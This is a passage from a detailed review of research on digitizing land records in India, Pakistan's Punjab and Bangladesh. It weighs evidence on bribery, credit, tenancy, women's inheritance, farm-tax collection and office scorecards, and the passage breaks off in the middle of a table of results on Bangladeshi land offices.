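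In those five, the average number of trips for a mutation fell from nearly four to 2.8, and the wait on each trip fell from about three hours to two. Many people kept using agents in four of the five, but in Gujarat both agents and bribes almost disappeared. The Gujarat result would be the survey's most encouraging if the sample were larger, but only 42 respondents there described a mutation under the paper system.

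### Deeds and the people who write them

The twelve-state survey covered copies of the record of rights in ten states and the registration of deeds in eleven, usually with about 800 users of each service per state. The averages below also allow the two services to be compared.

| | Copy, paper | Copy, computerized | Deed, paper | Deed, computerized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
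| Minutes waiting per trip | 142 | 99 | 148 | 87 |
| Days until the document was ready | 21 | 15 | 33 | 13 |
| Users who paid a bribe | 39% | 23% | 23% | 17% |
| Average bribe, among those who paid | Rs 129 | Rs 89 | Rs 1,069 | Rs 1,082 |
| Users who went through an agent | 18% | 21% | 50% | 47% |

Almost a quarter of users still paid a bribe for a computerized copy, so bribery at Bhoomi's kiosks was unusually rare. Half of the ten states had eliminated these bribes or cut them sharply, while in Orissa they became slightly more common. In *Learning from Impact Assessment of e-Governance Projects in India*, Bhatnagar, Rama Rao and colleagues conclude from such differences that the projects had failed to adopt the best practices available. At deed offices, registration took 20 days less than before, the largest time saving in the table, but the proportion of users who paid bribes hardly changed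 and the average bribe stayed the same.

The Ahmedabad team used the same method to study Bhoomi and KAVERI, Karnataka's computerized deed registration system. In 2006, fewer than 1 percent of Bhoomi users paid a bribe, but more than 20 percent of KAVERI transactions involved one. Bhatnagar and Singh attribute the difference to process reform. Bhoomi handled mutation requests in order of arrival and gave applicants a receipt, whereas KAVERI only automated parts of the old routine. That may be part of the reason, but handling mutations in order doesn't explain why people stopped paying bribes for copies. A simpler explanation is that officials have nothing to decide when they print a copy.

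Their results for CARD in Andhra Pradesh are also mixed. Registration time fell from 4.7 days to 1.8, but CARD was the only one of eight projects whose users rated the quality of service lower after computerization than before. Waiting areas and queues were no better, and documents contained about as many errors as before. In a 2004 study, Jonathan Caseley called the reform a façade.

Bribes could survive computerization by passing through intermediaries. Most people register a deed only two or three times in their lives, so they hire a document writer or agent who knows the office. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer pays a writer Rs 2,500 to get his deed registered, and the writer passes Rs 1,000 of it to a clerk who might otherwise find fault with the papers. The buyer never meets the clerk, so if an interviewer asks whether he paid a bribe, he can honestly say no. CARD's software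 could calculate the duty and scan the deed in minutes without changing this arrangement, and the clerk could now handle more deeds in a day.

The Department of Information Technology describes several things that keep agents in business. Some offices did not publicize which documents they required, so people either wasted a trip or hired someone who knew. When a machine broke down or too many people came at once, the queue became disorderly and touts sold places at the front. A rule requiring an official to inspect a property before registration gave him another chance to ask for money. Some bribes also benefit the person who pays them, such as a buyer who has no reason to complain about an official who helps him declare a low price and save on stamp duty.

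If some of the money paid to agents goes to officials, the surveys understate bribery most for deeds, where half of all users went through an agent. The department's figures can't show by how much, because nobody traced the money past the agent. Bribery was, however, common where many users relied on agents.

### People the surveys missed

All these surveys asked people to remember the paper system, which in some of the twelve states had disappeared eight to ten years earlier. The department concedes that it doesn't know which way this biased the answers. Nostalgia would have made computerization look less useful than it was, while a recent good experience at the kiosk might have made it look more useful. In some states, the research firms found that respondents were reluctant to talk about bribes, so a reported rate of zero there is very weak evidence that nobody paid them.

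A more serious problem is that a survey of users leaves out people who never managed to use the service. The firms noted that women seldom left the house in a few states, so their samples consisted mostly of men. They also dropped some people who relied on agents and could not follow questions asking for numerical ratings. These people may have been the easiest to overcharge.

The Gulbarga survey took place in villages, so it included people who had never seen a kiosk, but only about eight of its 1,478 respondents were landless. Although 81 percent of respondents said tenancy existed in the district, the researchers found only 18 tenants in the official record, the same number as before computerization.

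The figures are also old. *The Ground Reality* (Sukumaran, 2025), an article in *India Today*, reported that 67 percent of Karnataka's record updates in a year now happened automatically. If so, officials have lost the chance to demand money for those updates. A new survey would be most useful for the remaining updates, where an official still has to decide whether an objection is valid.

The surveys also didn't track what happened to the land after people got their records. Around 2004, Goutham Venki and about a dozen others from a community of migrant stoneworkers used a Bhoomi office to look up land that a powerful landlord had taken from his great-grandfather. They found that the landlord had just sold it to a property developer. Venki sued and won, according to India TV, but he had to borrow Rs 120,000 from a loan shark at 60 percent interest in the process. A survey at the kiosk would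 have correctly counted him as someone who got his record quickly and cheaply. That was valuable to him, but the survey would have missed both the land he recovered and the debt.

This may be why a study by the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore reported in 2005 that corruption had not declined and that "land sharks" had gained most. Bhatnagar and Singh suggest that evaluations of the same project disagree partly because of small samples and loose methods. But a farmer buying a copy for Rs 15 wants something different from officials than a broker trying to sell a disputed plot near a growing city, and the price of one service can fall while the price of the other stays high.

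Most farmers in Gulbarga wanted an RTC for a crop loan, and 63 percent of respondents there said that loans had become easier to get. De also examined commercial bank lending in rural Karnataka from 1992 to 2003. Lending was above its earlier trend in 2002 and 2003, but chance could explain the difference. Two years are too few to rule out an effect. De also noted that banks required more than an RTC. A borrower still needed a certificate from every bank in the taluk stating that she owed it nothing, a search of 13 years of deed registry records, and another farmer willing to guarantee the loan.

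## Bank credit after deed offices were computerized in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh, which then included today's Telangana, offers a better test of whether computerization changed bank credit than De's two years of data from Karnataka. Its 387 deed offices switched from paper to computers at different times between February 1999 and March 2005, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Deininger and Goyal (2012) made this comparison in *Going digital* with data from 1995 to 2007 and found a modest rise in credit in towns and none in villages.

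### Lending in towns

Commercial banks in India must report their lending each quarter to the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank. World Bank economists Deininger and Goyal used these reports for the area around each deed office, along with counts of the mortgages, sales and other transfers registered there. In the World Bank's *Benefits of Land Registry Digitization*, Goyal reports that computerization raised credit in a completely urban area by an estimated 10.5 percent on average. The effect was about 3 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 15 percent after that. Registered mortgages grew faster, by about 18 percent in the first two years and 32 percent later.

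This is probably because banks could now check for existing mortgages online. CARD didn't change what any deed said, so the study comes close to isolating the value of making deeds easier to search.

Lending would start slowly if loan officers took time to trust the new searches. But the same pattern would appear if the first offices to switch were in towns that were growing faster anyway. Deininger and Nagarajan (2010), in *Land Reforms, Poverty Reduction, and Economic Growth*, describe best practice in India as starting with the busiest offices and then moving to the quieter ones. They don't say that Andhra Pradesh did this. If it did, the gap in lending between the early towns and the others might have widened every year even without computerization.

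A property boom in the towns that computerized early should have pushed up registered sales as well as mortgages. Deininger and Goyal found no effect on sales, which is some reassurance that a boom doesn't explain the rise in credit. A smaller problem is that no office was still on paper after March 2005, so the offices that had switched late became the only baseline. If they were still gaining from the switch, the estimate would tend to be too low.

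*Going digital* (Deininger and Goyal, 2010), an earlier working paper version of the study, used data from 1997 onwards and found the same split between town and village. It also estimated the effect of a state cut in stamp duty, the tax people pay to register a deed, and found it was much larger than the effect of computerization. It reached a less favorable conclusion than the 2012 article, which was that the impact of computerization would "remain marginal" without further changes to the property rights system. The 2012 abstract leaves out the tax comparison, though it still calls the gains "quantitatively modest".

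### Why villages gained nothing

CARD made the deed registry faster to search. In towns, the registry held the only documents showing who owned a property. It was less useful in villages, which also had the record of rights. According to Goyal, that record was easier to access than the deed registry, more up to date, and more often used.

The state had also computerized its village records, but it neither maintained the database nor linked it to the deed offices. Deininger and Nagarajan's comparison of Indian states lists Andhra Pradesh's registry as "Completed" and its computerized land records as "Not operational". After a sale, a bank that checked both records could therefore find two different owners, and searching one record faster would not have helped it determine which was correct.

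Goyal writes that they expected a weaker effect in villages for these reasons. The explanation is plausible, but it may be incomplete. De found that banks in Karnataka wanted a 13-year search of the deed registry even for farm loans. If rural banks in Andhra Pradesh asked for the same, CARD should have saved them some trouble, but they lent no more. Perhaps something other than information limited rural lending. Subramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Property rights, factor allocation and household welfare*, note that the Reserve Bank tells banks to put 18 percent of their lending into agriculture. A branch that lends to meet a target may lend the same amount however good the records are.

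If Goyal's reasoning is right, rural credit should have responded to digitization in Karnataka, where the village record was the part that worked. Nobody has run an equally good test there.

### Who took out the mortgages

The new credit went to people with urban property to mortgage, which excluded tenants and people living in a house that legally belonged to someone else. The study can't show whether the borrowers were rich or poor, because its data are totals for each deed office. The extra lending in a town could be hundreds of family loans or one loan to a developer who mortgaged an office block.

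Goyal suggests that mortgages grew faster than credit because new people were borrowing, rather than existing borrowers taking larger loans. De Soto would have predicted new borrowers. But the two growth rates are hard to compare because bank credit also includes loans without mortgages. If mortgages made up 40 percent of lending, 32 percent more of them at the old average size would raise total credit by about 13 percent. That is close to the 15 percent that Deininger and Goyal estimated, so the new loans need not have been smaller than the old ones. More mortgages also don't necessarily mean more borrowers, because an owner with five buildings can register five mortgages.

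Some of the gain may have been lending that banks moved from towns still waiting for computers. Suppose banks lend Rs 100 million in each of two towns. One town gets computers, and a bank moves Rs 5 million of lending there from the other. The first town now has Rs 105 million in loans and the second has Rs 95 million, so the comparison shows a gain of Rs 10 million although total lending hasn't changed. Some would-be borrowers in the second town would miss out on loans, but they would appear in the study only as part of a slower-growing comparison group.

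The evidence fits either a broad gain for urban homeowners or a gain captured by a few with large holdings. *Assessing the Use of Land as Collateral for Accessing Credit* (Sanan, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) reports scattered evidence that larger landholders in rural India are more likely to borrow against their land. If the same is true in towns, better-off owners probably gained most in rupees, even if many smaller owners gained something.

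### Sales that did not rise

Computerization had no effect on the volume of registered sales, gifts, inheritances or leases. If developers had used the new system to buy land on a large scale, registered sales might have risen, so the result is weak evidence against the critics.

A count of sales doesn't show who bought or whether sellers got a fair price. A town could have 1,000 sales a year both before and after computerization, while developers' purchases rose from 50 to 300.

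Many transfers also never reach the register. Deininger and Nagarajan write that high fees encourage people to deal informally. An owner under pressure may sign a private agreement and leave, and someone who loses land to a forged claim or a threat may not sign anything. A developer who needs thirty neighbouring plots might collect agreements for years before registering a single sale. (In some other states, Deininger and Nagarajan report, registered transfers did increase after computerization. But those states had also cut stamp duty, which could have brought existing deals onto the register.)

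Total land sales could also have stayed about the same because forced sales fell while developers bought more. Deininger and Nagarajan analysed a survey that followed rural families from 1982 to 1999, mostly before computerization. Repeated droughts or floods made families more likely to sell land, but access to a bank offset a little under half of that effect. If CARD made it easier to get a mortgage, some owners in trouble may have borrowed instead of having to sell.

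CARD is only a partial test of Gurstein's argument. In his account, well-off people searched Karnataka's village records for weak titles and clerical errors. Buyers in Andhra Pradesh could look up old deeds and mortgages, but the state had no working database of village records. A better study would use the names on the deeds to count how many plots each buyer acquired before and after an office switched to computers.

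### Whose name is on the record

Later research on Indian land records and credit is mixed. In *Does the quality of land records affect credit access of households* (2021), Thomas and Uday compared states and found only a weak link between land record quality and household borrowing. States differ in so many other ways that this comparison could easily miss a real effect or produce a false one.

Subramanian and Kumar ran an experiment in 84 villages in northern Karnataka, starting in 2013. Bhoomi had been running for more than a decade, but land there was often still recorded in the name of a farmer's parent or grandparent. Farmers in every village got a brochure and a wall calendar explaining how to qualify for bank loans, subsidies and crop insurance. In 43 villages chosen at random, research assistants also visited each year to go through the conditions and, if farmers asked, explain how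 to put the land in their own names. Over four years, 217 of the 310 households in those 43 villages changed the records, compared with none of the 402 households in the other villages.

The visited farmers got cheaper credit, invested more in their crops and earned more from farming. Banks charged no interest on crop loans below Rs 300,000, while informal lenders in the area charged about 44 percent a year.

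Both groups had Bhoomi, so it can't explain the difference between them. Changing the name on the record may account for only part of the benefit, because the assistants also used their visits to explain how to qualify for a bank loan. Either way, the result supports Gurstein's point that people need help to use a record, even a computerized one. It also fits the 2010 finding on stamp duty, because changing the records cost 6.65 percent of the land's value in official fees and duty, before any bribes. Subramanian and Kumar estimate that farmers recovered the cost within three years, but many found it hard to pay up front.

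The largest recent programme is SVAMITVA, which the central government began in 2020. Drones map the inhabited parts of villages, where houses often had no ownership papers, and state governments issue property cards to the owners. *Credit impacts of documenting rights to rural habitation land* (Deininger, Das and colleagues, 2024), an exploratory draft, found that bank lending rose within one to two years in Madhya Pradesh but not in other states. Madhya Pradesh had connected the cards to its digital land records, its revenue courts and a register of loans secured on property. Andhra Pradesh lacked such links, so the finding supports Goyal's explanation for why villages there gained nothing.

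A newer, more positive evaluation by the Indian Institute of Management, Ahmedabad found that credit uptake rose by about 6.5 percent across several states, including Maharashtra and Gujarat, according to ThePrint's *SVAMITVA maps 3.3L villages, unlocks Rs 135L cr in rural land value* (2026). But banks had made only about 10,900 loans using the cards themselves, out of more than 31 million cards issued, or roughly one loan for every 2,900 cards. The loans averaged about Rs 1.5 million, which is a lot for a village household. A few very large loans could have raised the average, but it doesn't suggest that poor families are the main users so far.

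*Unlocking Rural Property Rights* (Ghosh, Ghosh and Sinha, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about who gains. It estimates that home loans grew by 23 percent in districts with SVAMITVA relative to those without it, and by a further 21 percent for borrowers from disadvantaged castes. Among women, the increase was about 25 percent for those with the smallest loans and about 2 percent for those with the largest. If these figures are right, they are the best evidence so far that better property records can help poorer borrowers most.

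There are several reasons to be careful with these estimates. The study compares districts, so it can't identify which borrowers had a card. It measures the size of loans, not how many families got one for the first time. The five estimates for women average only about 6 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the overall estimate of 23 percent. The confidence interval printed for disadvantaged castes, 0.2145 to 0.2681, doesn't include the estimate itself, 0.2110, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Two of the three authors work for the State Bank of India, a large lender with an interest in the subject.

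Andhra Pradesh has since connected its deed offices to its land records. NIC, the central government's computing agency, lists mutation processing linked to the deed offices among the features of the state's land records software. Nationally, banks in 406 districts can now check mortgages online, according to the news item *19 States Now Offer Digital Land Records for Easy Download & Verification*. Researchers could repeat the rural part of Deininger and Goyal's study, preferably with data on each borrower's landholding.

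## Tenancy, inheritance and taxes after digitization in Pakistan's Punjab

Besides making borrowing easier, a clear land record lets owners rent out land with less fear of losing it and lets heirs claim shares that their relatives would otherwise keep. Between them, three studies of the staggered roll-out of digitized records in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, found that landlords, tenant farmers and some daughters gained. Larger landowners also had an unplanned gain, because the officials who lost control of the land records also collected the farm tax and began to collect much less of it.

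### From the patwari to the service centre

Until 2011, about 8,000 patwaris kept paper records for some 20 million landowners, sometimes in cloth bags. Only the patwari could issue the certified copy an owner needed to sell or mortgage land or get an electricity connection. In a 2009 survey, 65 percent of respondents said they could not get service without an unofficial payment.

Between 2011 and 2015, the provincial government moved the land records into a database and opened about 150 service centres, roughly one per subdistrict. Staff look up the record by national identity number, take the visitor's thumbprint and photograph, and print a copy. *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (Pott, 2017), the World Bank's final review of the US$115 million project, found that getting a copy took 15 minutes, down from two weeks, and recording a sale took one day, down from 51.

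Punjab went further than Karnataka by hiring new people at its centres to handle mutations, which Karnataka's Bhoomi system left with the existing revenue staff. Punjab's patwaris kept the rest of their work, which includes inspecting crops, reporting who is farming each plot, and helping to assess and collect the farm tax.

Patwaris also checked the new database against their own registers, for about Rs 5,000 (US$48) per village. *The Punjab Example* (2018) reports that the project digitized 56 million records and corrected five million of them. As in Karnataka, though, checking against the registers would not catch a patwari who had falsified his register years earlier. Siddique and Naurin (2022) point out in *Land Titles in Punjab* that the record is still only presumptive, as in India.

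### More renting and larger farms

If one local official controls the only record of who owns a field, the owner takes a risk by leaving it to a tenant and moving to the city. Some owners therefore keep farming land they would rather rent out. *Digitization and Development* (Beg 2022) used household surveys from 2005 to 2015 to test whether the service centres changed this. The estimates below come from the full working version (Beg 2021) and are for a district where every centre has opened.

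| | Before the reform | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Landowning households that rent out land | 21.9% | +6.1 points |
| Landowning households that farm | 78.6% | −9.8 points |
| Share of landowners' income from farming | 65% | −8.0 points |
| Acres rented for cash, per farming household | 1.6 | +0.9 |
| Total acres farmed, per farming household | 7.1 | +1.1 |
| Rural households that own farmland | 42.0% | no clear change |
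| Landowning households that sold some land in the past year | 1.0% | no clear change |

Most of the additional renting was for cash. Sharecropping, in which the landlord takes part of the harvest, did not change. Beg suggests this is because landlords and sharecroppers usually live in the same village, where the landlord can watch the land. An owner who has moved away depends more on the record.

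Land also moved to more productive farmers. Beg ranked the farmers in each district by how much they produced from a given amount of land, labour and other inputs, and found that the farms of the top quarter grew about 24 percent more than those of the bottom quarter. District cereal yields rose by about 5 percent, although the evidence is weaker. Beg still found the effect on renting when using simpler methods, but the increase in farm size was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

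Landowning households' total income rose by about 22 percent. Tenants gained too, since landless farmers farmed about two more acres on average. But the share of farming households that rented any land hardly changed, so most of the extra acres probably went to people who were already renting. Landless labourers who wanted to start farming may have been no better off. Beg doesn't estimate rents per acre, so it's unclear how landlords and tenants divided the gain.

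Beg writes that lower-income households drove the increase in renting out, but it is safer to conclude only that poorer owners probably shared in the gain. Renting out rose by 8.6 points among the poorest quarter of landowners and 4.6 points among the richest, a difference that chance could easily explain. The surveys also interviewed different households each time, so Beg had to group them by their income at the time of the interview, which could already include rent. A poor owner who started renting out land might therefore have moved into a higher income group.

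The lack of any change in ownership is some evidence against the critics, but it is weaker than it looks. So few households sell land in a given year that sales could have doubled within the margin of error. Beg also measured sales only among households that still owned land, which excludes those that sold everything. Those households would have lowered the share of rural households with land, but the margin of error on that share is about six percentage points either way. Any that moved to a city would not have been in the rural sample.

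### Daughters who inherited land

Pakistani law entitles daughters to inherit land, but male relatives have often kept it from them. *Digital Land Records as a Women Empowerment Policy*, by Hana Zahir of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, repeats accounts from southern Punjab of men who brought a male friend in a full veil to the revenue office to pose as a sister willingly giving up her share. At the service centres, the family must bring a certificate from the national identity agency confirming the number of heirs, and every heir must give a thumbprint.

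The International Growth Centre's *Strengthening women's property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities* describes a study of whether the reform helped women inherit land. The study used a 2018 survey to compare women whose fathers died before the reform reached their subdistrict with those whose fathers died after, controlling for the year of death. Women whose fathers died after the reform were 8.7 percentage points more likely to have inherited land and kept it, an increase of about two-thirds from the earlier rate of 12.9 percent. The sample included women whose fathers may have had no land to leave, so the 78 percent who did not inherit and keep land after the reform were not all denied an inheritance.

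A woman can inherit land on paper and then sign it over to her brothers. Even if she keeps it, she may not control it. Zahir (2024) argues that access and control are matters of degree, which may partly explain why basic figures on women's land ownership conflict. The International Growth Centre says that 2 percent of women in rural Pakistan own land, while Zahir writes that a majority of Pakistani women do.

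Besides the centres, Zahir notes, the province introduced measures in 2012 to enforce women's inheritance rights. Developing Economics' *Is women's access to land path dependent?* describes one, which it dates to 2015, that requires revenue officials to transfer each heir's share even if the family never applies. A rule that took effect everywhere at once shouldn't bias the study's comparison unless officials could enforce it only where they had computerized records. In that case, the study credits the centres with some of the rule's effect. *Do Legal and Institutional Reforms in Punjab, Pakistan Protect Women's Inherited Land* is more pessimistic, arguing that not much has changed in women's inheritance despite the new laws, help desks and digital records. This view and the study's findings can both be true, since a large improvement on a very low base still leaves most daughters without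 land.

The less welcome findings are preliminary, and the International Growth Centre gives no effect sizes for them. Among women from landowning families, those whose fathers died after the reform were more likely to be married from age 18 and to have children by 20. They were also more likely to marry without their full consent, and to have husbands who were much older, less educated or lower paid. Girls in landowning families attended school less, even while their fathers were alive. Women who turned 18 after the reform were less likely to have a national identity card.

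The researchers suggest that some families were trying to get around the new system. Marrying a daughter off young keeps her out of the negotiations over her father's land, and marrying her to a cousin keeps the land in the family. The identity cards would fit this explanation best, because the centres learn who the heirs are from the national identity database, and a daughter who isn't in it can still lose her share. A family that once needed the patwari's help to leave her out could now do it years earlier by never registering her.

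Other families may have been making a trade rather than cheating. The researchers mention that parents who expect a daughter to inherit land may spend less on her schooling or her dowry. In that case, the land she receives overstates her gain. School attendance fell only in landowning families, which makes a general trend in girls' education a less likely cause, but the drop is consistent with either cheating or a trade.

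The International Growth Centre's policy brief *Strengthening female inheritance rights in Punjab* recommends giving more women legal identification and investing in girls' education. Giving more women identification would close the loophole directly. The researchers are now surveying landowning families by phone about dowries, marriages between cousins and land that fathers gave away before they died. The answers should help show which explanation is right.

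### Why the farm tax fell

Owners of farmland in Punjab owe an agricultural income tax. During the years of the study, the rate was Rs 300 to Rs 600 per cultivated acre, with nothing due below 12.5 acres. Owners of more than 50 acres instead paid a tax on their self-reported profits if that came to more. The owner owed the tax even if a tenant farmed the land.

Aman-Rana and Minaudier (2026), in *Spillovers in State Capacity Building*, collected the paper tax files and compared the 24 districts in the first two phases of the roll-out with the 12 in the third. Tax collection fell by Rs 6.74 per acre, or 47 percent of the earlier average of Rs 14.2. This estimate is imprecise and its statistical significance is borderline. An alternative estimate, which is less sensitive to a few districts with unusually high collections, is a fall of 39 percent and is more certain.

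Estimates of how far tax collections fell depend a good deal on the method. Aman-Rana and Minaudier's 2024 draft put the fall at 84 percent. Even in the published version, one calculation of what would happen with nearly every village computerized gives a fall of between 82 and 109 percent, though a fall of more than 100 percent is impossible. The fall itself is much better established than its size. Collections also seem to have stayed low for up to five years, so the fall was probably not just disruption while people got used to the new system.

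Taxes fell even though farmers had no less to tax. Satellite images showed no decline in vegetation, and surveys showed no decline in farm profits. Yet officials in the computerized districts reported 10 percent less cultivated land than before, and the tax they demanded fell by 45 percent. They also collected a smaller share of the tax they demanded. Among 78 officials whose careers the researchers could match to tax files, that share fell by 35 percentage points, from an average of 54 percent.

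These two falls are hard to reconcile with the 47 percent fall in total revenue. If demands fell by 45 percent and officials then collected about 19 percent of them instead of 54, revenue would have dropped by roughly 80 percent. Averages for different groups don't have to multiply exactly, but the gap is large. The matched officials are a small sample, and they may have done worse than most.

Officials collected less tax because they lost leverage over landowners. Before the reform, an official could hold up a landowner's certified copy, or refuse to settle a boundary dispute, until the owner paid the tax. Once the owner could get a copy at the service centre, this threat no longer worked. In a survey of 118 officials who had managed tax collection, 46 percent said digitization had made collection worse, and most of those blamed their loss of influence over taxpayers.

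Politicians had been part of the arrangement too. Many were large landowners who needed officials' help with their own land, and in return they helped officials collect tax from farmers. Officials said that after the reform, politicians came to them less often and were less willing to help.

The other explanation is that officials who could no longer charge for copies began taking bribes to understate the size of farms in tax assessments. That would account for the missing 10 percent of cultivated land. Aman-Rana and Minaudier have no direct evidence of such bribes, so they look at officials' incomes. They estimate that an official lost about Rs 16,800 a month in tips for land records, but those who answered reported that incomes had fallen by only about Rs 7,200. Bribes could have made up some of the difference.

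Officials are unlikely to have replaced all their lost tips with bribes for helping owners avoid tax. There were about 5,700 officials, so a gap of Rs 9,500 a month each comes to about Rs 650 million a year. The total loss of tax was about Rs 258 million, and few people would pay a bribe larger than the tax it saves them. Officials might also have started charging owners who were already avoiding tax. But it seems more likely that officials had never earned that much from tips, since the estimate assumes that every copy and transfer brought in Rs 305.

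### Who kept the unpaid tax

The tax files give totals for groups of villages, not individual taxpayers, so the tax rules are the best guide to who benefited. A family with 5 acres owed nothing before or after the reform. According to Beg, more than 80 percent of Punjab's farms are under 10 acres, so most small owners do not owe the tax. Tenants owed nothing either, however much land they farmed.

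An owner with 40 acres who had been paying the lowest rate in full would have paid Rs 12,000 a year. If her payment fell by 47 percent, she would save Rs 5,640. She would keep all of that if an official had lost the means to make her pay, but only Rs 3,640 if she had to give him Rs 2,000 for a low assessment. If the same percentages applied, an owner with 400 acres would save at least ten times as much.

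So the unpaid tax went to owners of more than 12.5 acres, probably mostly to the largest of them, with an unknown share going to officials. These owners were also best placed to resist paying, and digitization enlarged a tax break they already had. Before the reform, officials collected Rs 14.2 per cultivated acre across the province. At Rs 300 an acre, that equals the full tax on less than 5 percent of the land, and owners above the threshold almost certainly held far more.

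The lost tax revenue hurt whoever would have benefited from spending it. Aman-Rana and Minaudier calculate that Rs 258 million would have paid for a year of cash transfers to 13,729 families in Pakistan's main welfare programme. This is a small sum for a province of more than 80 million people, and the tax brought in about 3 percent of provincial revenue. Including the loss lowers their estimate of the reform's benefits from 1.82 to 1.70 rupees per rupee of public money, so the reform still looks worthwhile.

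Ordinary users probably saved more in bribes than the total tax saving, which went to far fewer people. The centres issued about 163,000 copies a month in 2016. If people had needed as many under the old system, and 65 percent of them had paid a tip of Rs 305, the tips would have come to about Rs 390 million a year. This estimate relies on officials' own reports of what people gave them and does not subtract the centres' fees. It averages only about Rs 200 per copy, spread over a great many people.

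The province could in principle have avoided the loss, for example by calculating each owner's tax from the new database instead of relying on the patwari's inspection. It gave tax collectors laptops and digitized crop inspections in 2021, but collection stayed low. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund made better collection of the farm tax a condition of its support for Pakistan, and Punjab passed a new tax law three months later. Aman-Rana and Minaudier write that the law did not seem designed to use the digital land records.

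### Complaints about the new service

The World Bank reported that almost 98 percent of the centres' clients were satisfied, and in a separate 2016 survey only 2 percent of households reported paying a bribe for computerized records. Siddique and Naurin, however, report that digitization caused farmers "more difficulties than convenience", with high costs, delays and informal payments. Their evidence comes from discussions with patwaris, who had lost income to the centres, and lawyers, who earn money when land transactions are complicated, so neither group is neutral.

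An article in The Express Tribune says that digitization increased corruption, and that illiteracy, lack of awareness and distance put the records out of poor farmers' reach. The claim about distance is easier to believe than the one about corruption, since each centre serves about 350,000 landholders, while a patwari covered only a few villages. Beg replies that people already had to travel to district offices to complete a transaction, so a single trip to the centre might save them time. That is true of sales, but someone who only wanted a copy of a record could previously have got it from the patwari nearby.

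Pott's figures support the complaint about awareness. The project aimed for 80 percent of landowners to know about the new system, but only 57 percent of the people surveyed, and 46 percent of the women, had heard of the centres before they needed one. Everyone surveyed was a client of a centre, so awareness was presumably lower among landowners who never visited one. The project interviewed no women for its baseline survey, so it is hard to say how their experience changed.

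For the LUMS article, Zahir interviewed a man and a woman from each of 12 families that had owned large estates since before 1947. Nine of the 12 men had visited a service centre in the past year, compared with three of the women. Most of the women thought the centres were for transferring land and did not realize they could also find out there what they owned.

The large landowners' opinions depended on where they lived. In central Punjab, those who had moved to the city liked the system because they could check their land from a distance and no longer had to rely on what the patwari told them. One man used the official record to show that his uncle and local officials had colluded to use his sister's land, and the uncle gave it back without a court case. In southern Punjab, where the families still lived by farming, all four men had been to a centre, but the patwari handled their paperwork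 and told them when to turn up. They said the reform had mainly added steps for which they had to "compensate" him.

The sample is tiny, but it suggests that surveys of bribery at the counter could miss payments to go-betweens here, as they could at India's deed offices. The database also lacks some of what patwaris know. Rahman (2021), in *Digital State, Analog Parts*, studied the later effort to digitize records in the city of Lahore, which was meant to eliminate patwaris. Officials there still relied on them to visit homes, question neighbours and work out who was related to whom, because otherwise nobody could identify the rightful owner.

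The patwaris also had bargaining power. In 2014 and 2015 they went on strike and refused to work on the new system. The province settled by promising them training, new field offices, and allowances for transport and stationery. Pott says these were meant to motivate the patwaris to support the reform, but they also compensated them for giving up an illegal income.

### Capture outside the database

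There is little sign that elites captured the benefits Punjab's reform was meant to provide. Copies of land records became cheaper for almost everyone, poorer owners seem to have rented out more land, landless farmers got more land to farm, and more daughters inherited. Absentee landlords also gained, as Gurstein would have predicted.

The wealthy gained most clearly from weaker collection of a tax that had no formal connection to the land records project. Before digitization, the patwari's control of the records let him press poor farmers for bribes and also let the state press rich farmers for tax. The reform weakened both kinds of pressure. Aman-Rana and Minaudier cite a service centre survey that found satisfied users with both large and small holdings, but noticing the lost tax would have required checking a different set of files.

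The inheritance results suggest that capture can also happen inside a household, although debates about land records usually focus on conflicts between villagers and outsiders or between rich and poor families. A brother who keeps his sister's share takes land from someone with a legal right to it, and the family may be quite poor. In these cases, the thumbprint rule helped the sister more than making the record public did, because it required her to be present. It also gave families a reason to keep women out of the identity database.

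These studies can't show whether developers used the records to find cheap land. The household surveys cover rural families, and the tax and inheritance studies do not measure purchases. The project dealt with rural land, while separate city agencies held the urban records. A developer buying up plots on the outskirts of Lahore between 2011 and 2015 could have made large profits without changing any of the estimates much.

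## Experiments with training, monitoring and scorecards

Under a paper system, an official's superiors may learn of a delay only if somebody complains. A database stores the date of every application and decision, so superiors can compare offices across the country without visiting them. Researchers in Bangladesh and the Indian state of Telangana tested whether this kind of supervision improves service, and a team in Bihar tried training villagers to use the online records themselves. All three studies chose the offices or villages by lottery, so the groups compared should differ only by chance. However, governments had started digitizing in both groups, so the trials measure the effect of adding supervision or training to a digital system, not the effect of digitization itself.

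### Scorecards for land offices in Bangladesh

Bangladesh began taking mutation applications online in 2017. In each subdistrict, a junior civil servant called the assistant commissioner for land has 45 working days to approve or reject each one.

At first, the government made little use of the new data. Rahman, Chowdhury and colleagues (2019), in *Encouraging new landowners in Bangladesh to complete the registration of their land*, reported that, as far as they knew, nobody was systematically using the system to monitor local offices. Their study tested a leaflet that urged new owners to apply for a mutation. Deed offices in half of 46 subdistricts handed it out. The leaflet had no significant effect, but so much data was missing that the study could have failed to detect a real one. Only about 30 percent of some 30,000 land transfers led to a mutation application within three months. Even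 if the true figure is somewhat higher, many new owners did not apply and so could not benefit from faster processing.

*Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption* (Mattsson, 2025) reports a trial of scorecards based on the data. The trial, run with the government, covered 311 land offices, about 60 percent of the country's total. From September 2018 to March 2020, officials in the treatment group received a monthly scorecard showing how many applications they had processed within 45 working days and how many had been waiting longer. It also ranked them against other offices and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of each official's superiors got copies, including the one who writes the official's annual performance report.

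Data on just over a million applications show that the scorecards worked as intended. The share processed on time rose by 6 percentage points, or 11 percent, and processing times fell by about 12 percent. The effect did not fade over the 16 months.

To measure bribes, interviewers asked applicants at 112 of the offices what a person like them would normally pay. The average answer was 6,718 taka (US$80), almost six times the official fee. Mattsson estimates that scorecards raised this amount by 15 percent. Chance could explain the increase, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 4 percent.

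The average conceals a difference between offices that were slow when the trial began and offices that were already fast.

| | Slow offices | Fast offices |
|---|---|---|
| Applications on time, without scorecards | 42% | 69% |
| Change with scorecards | +11.5 points | +1.1 points (no clear change) |
| Typical bribe, without scorecards | 6,726 taka | 5,455 taka |
| Change with scorecards | −99 taka (no clear change) | +2,069 taka |

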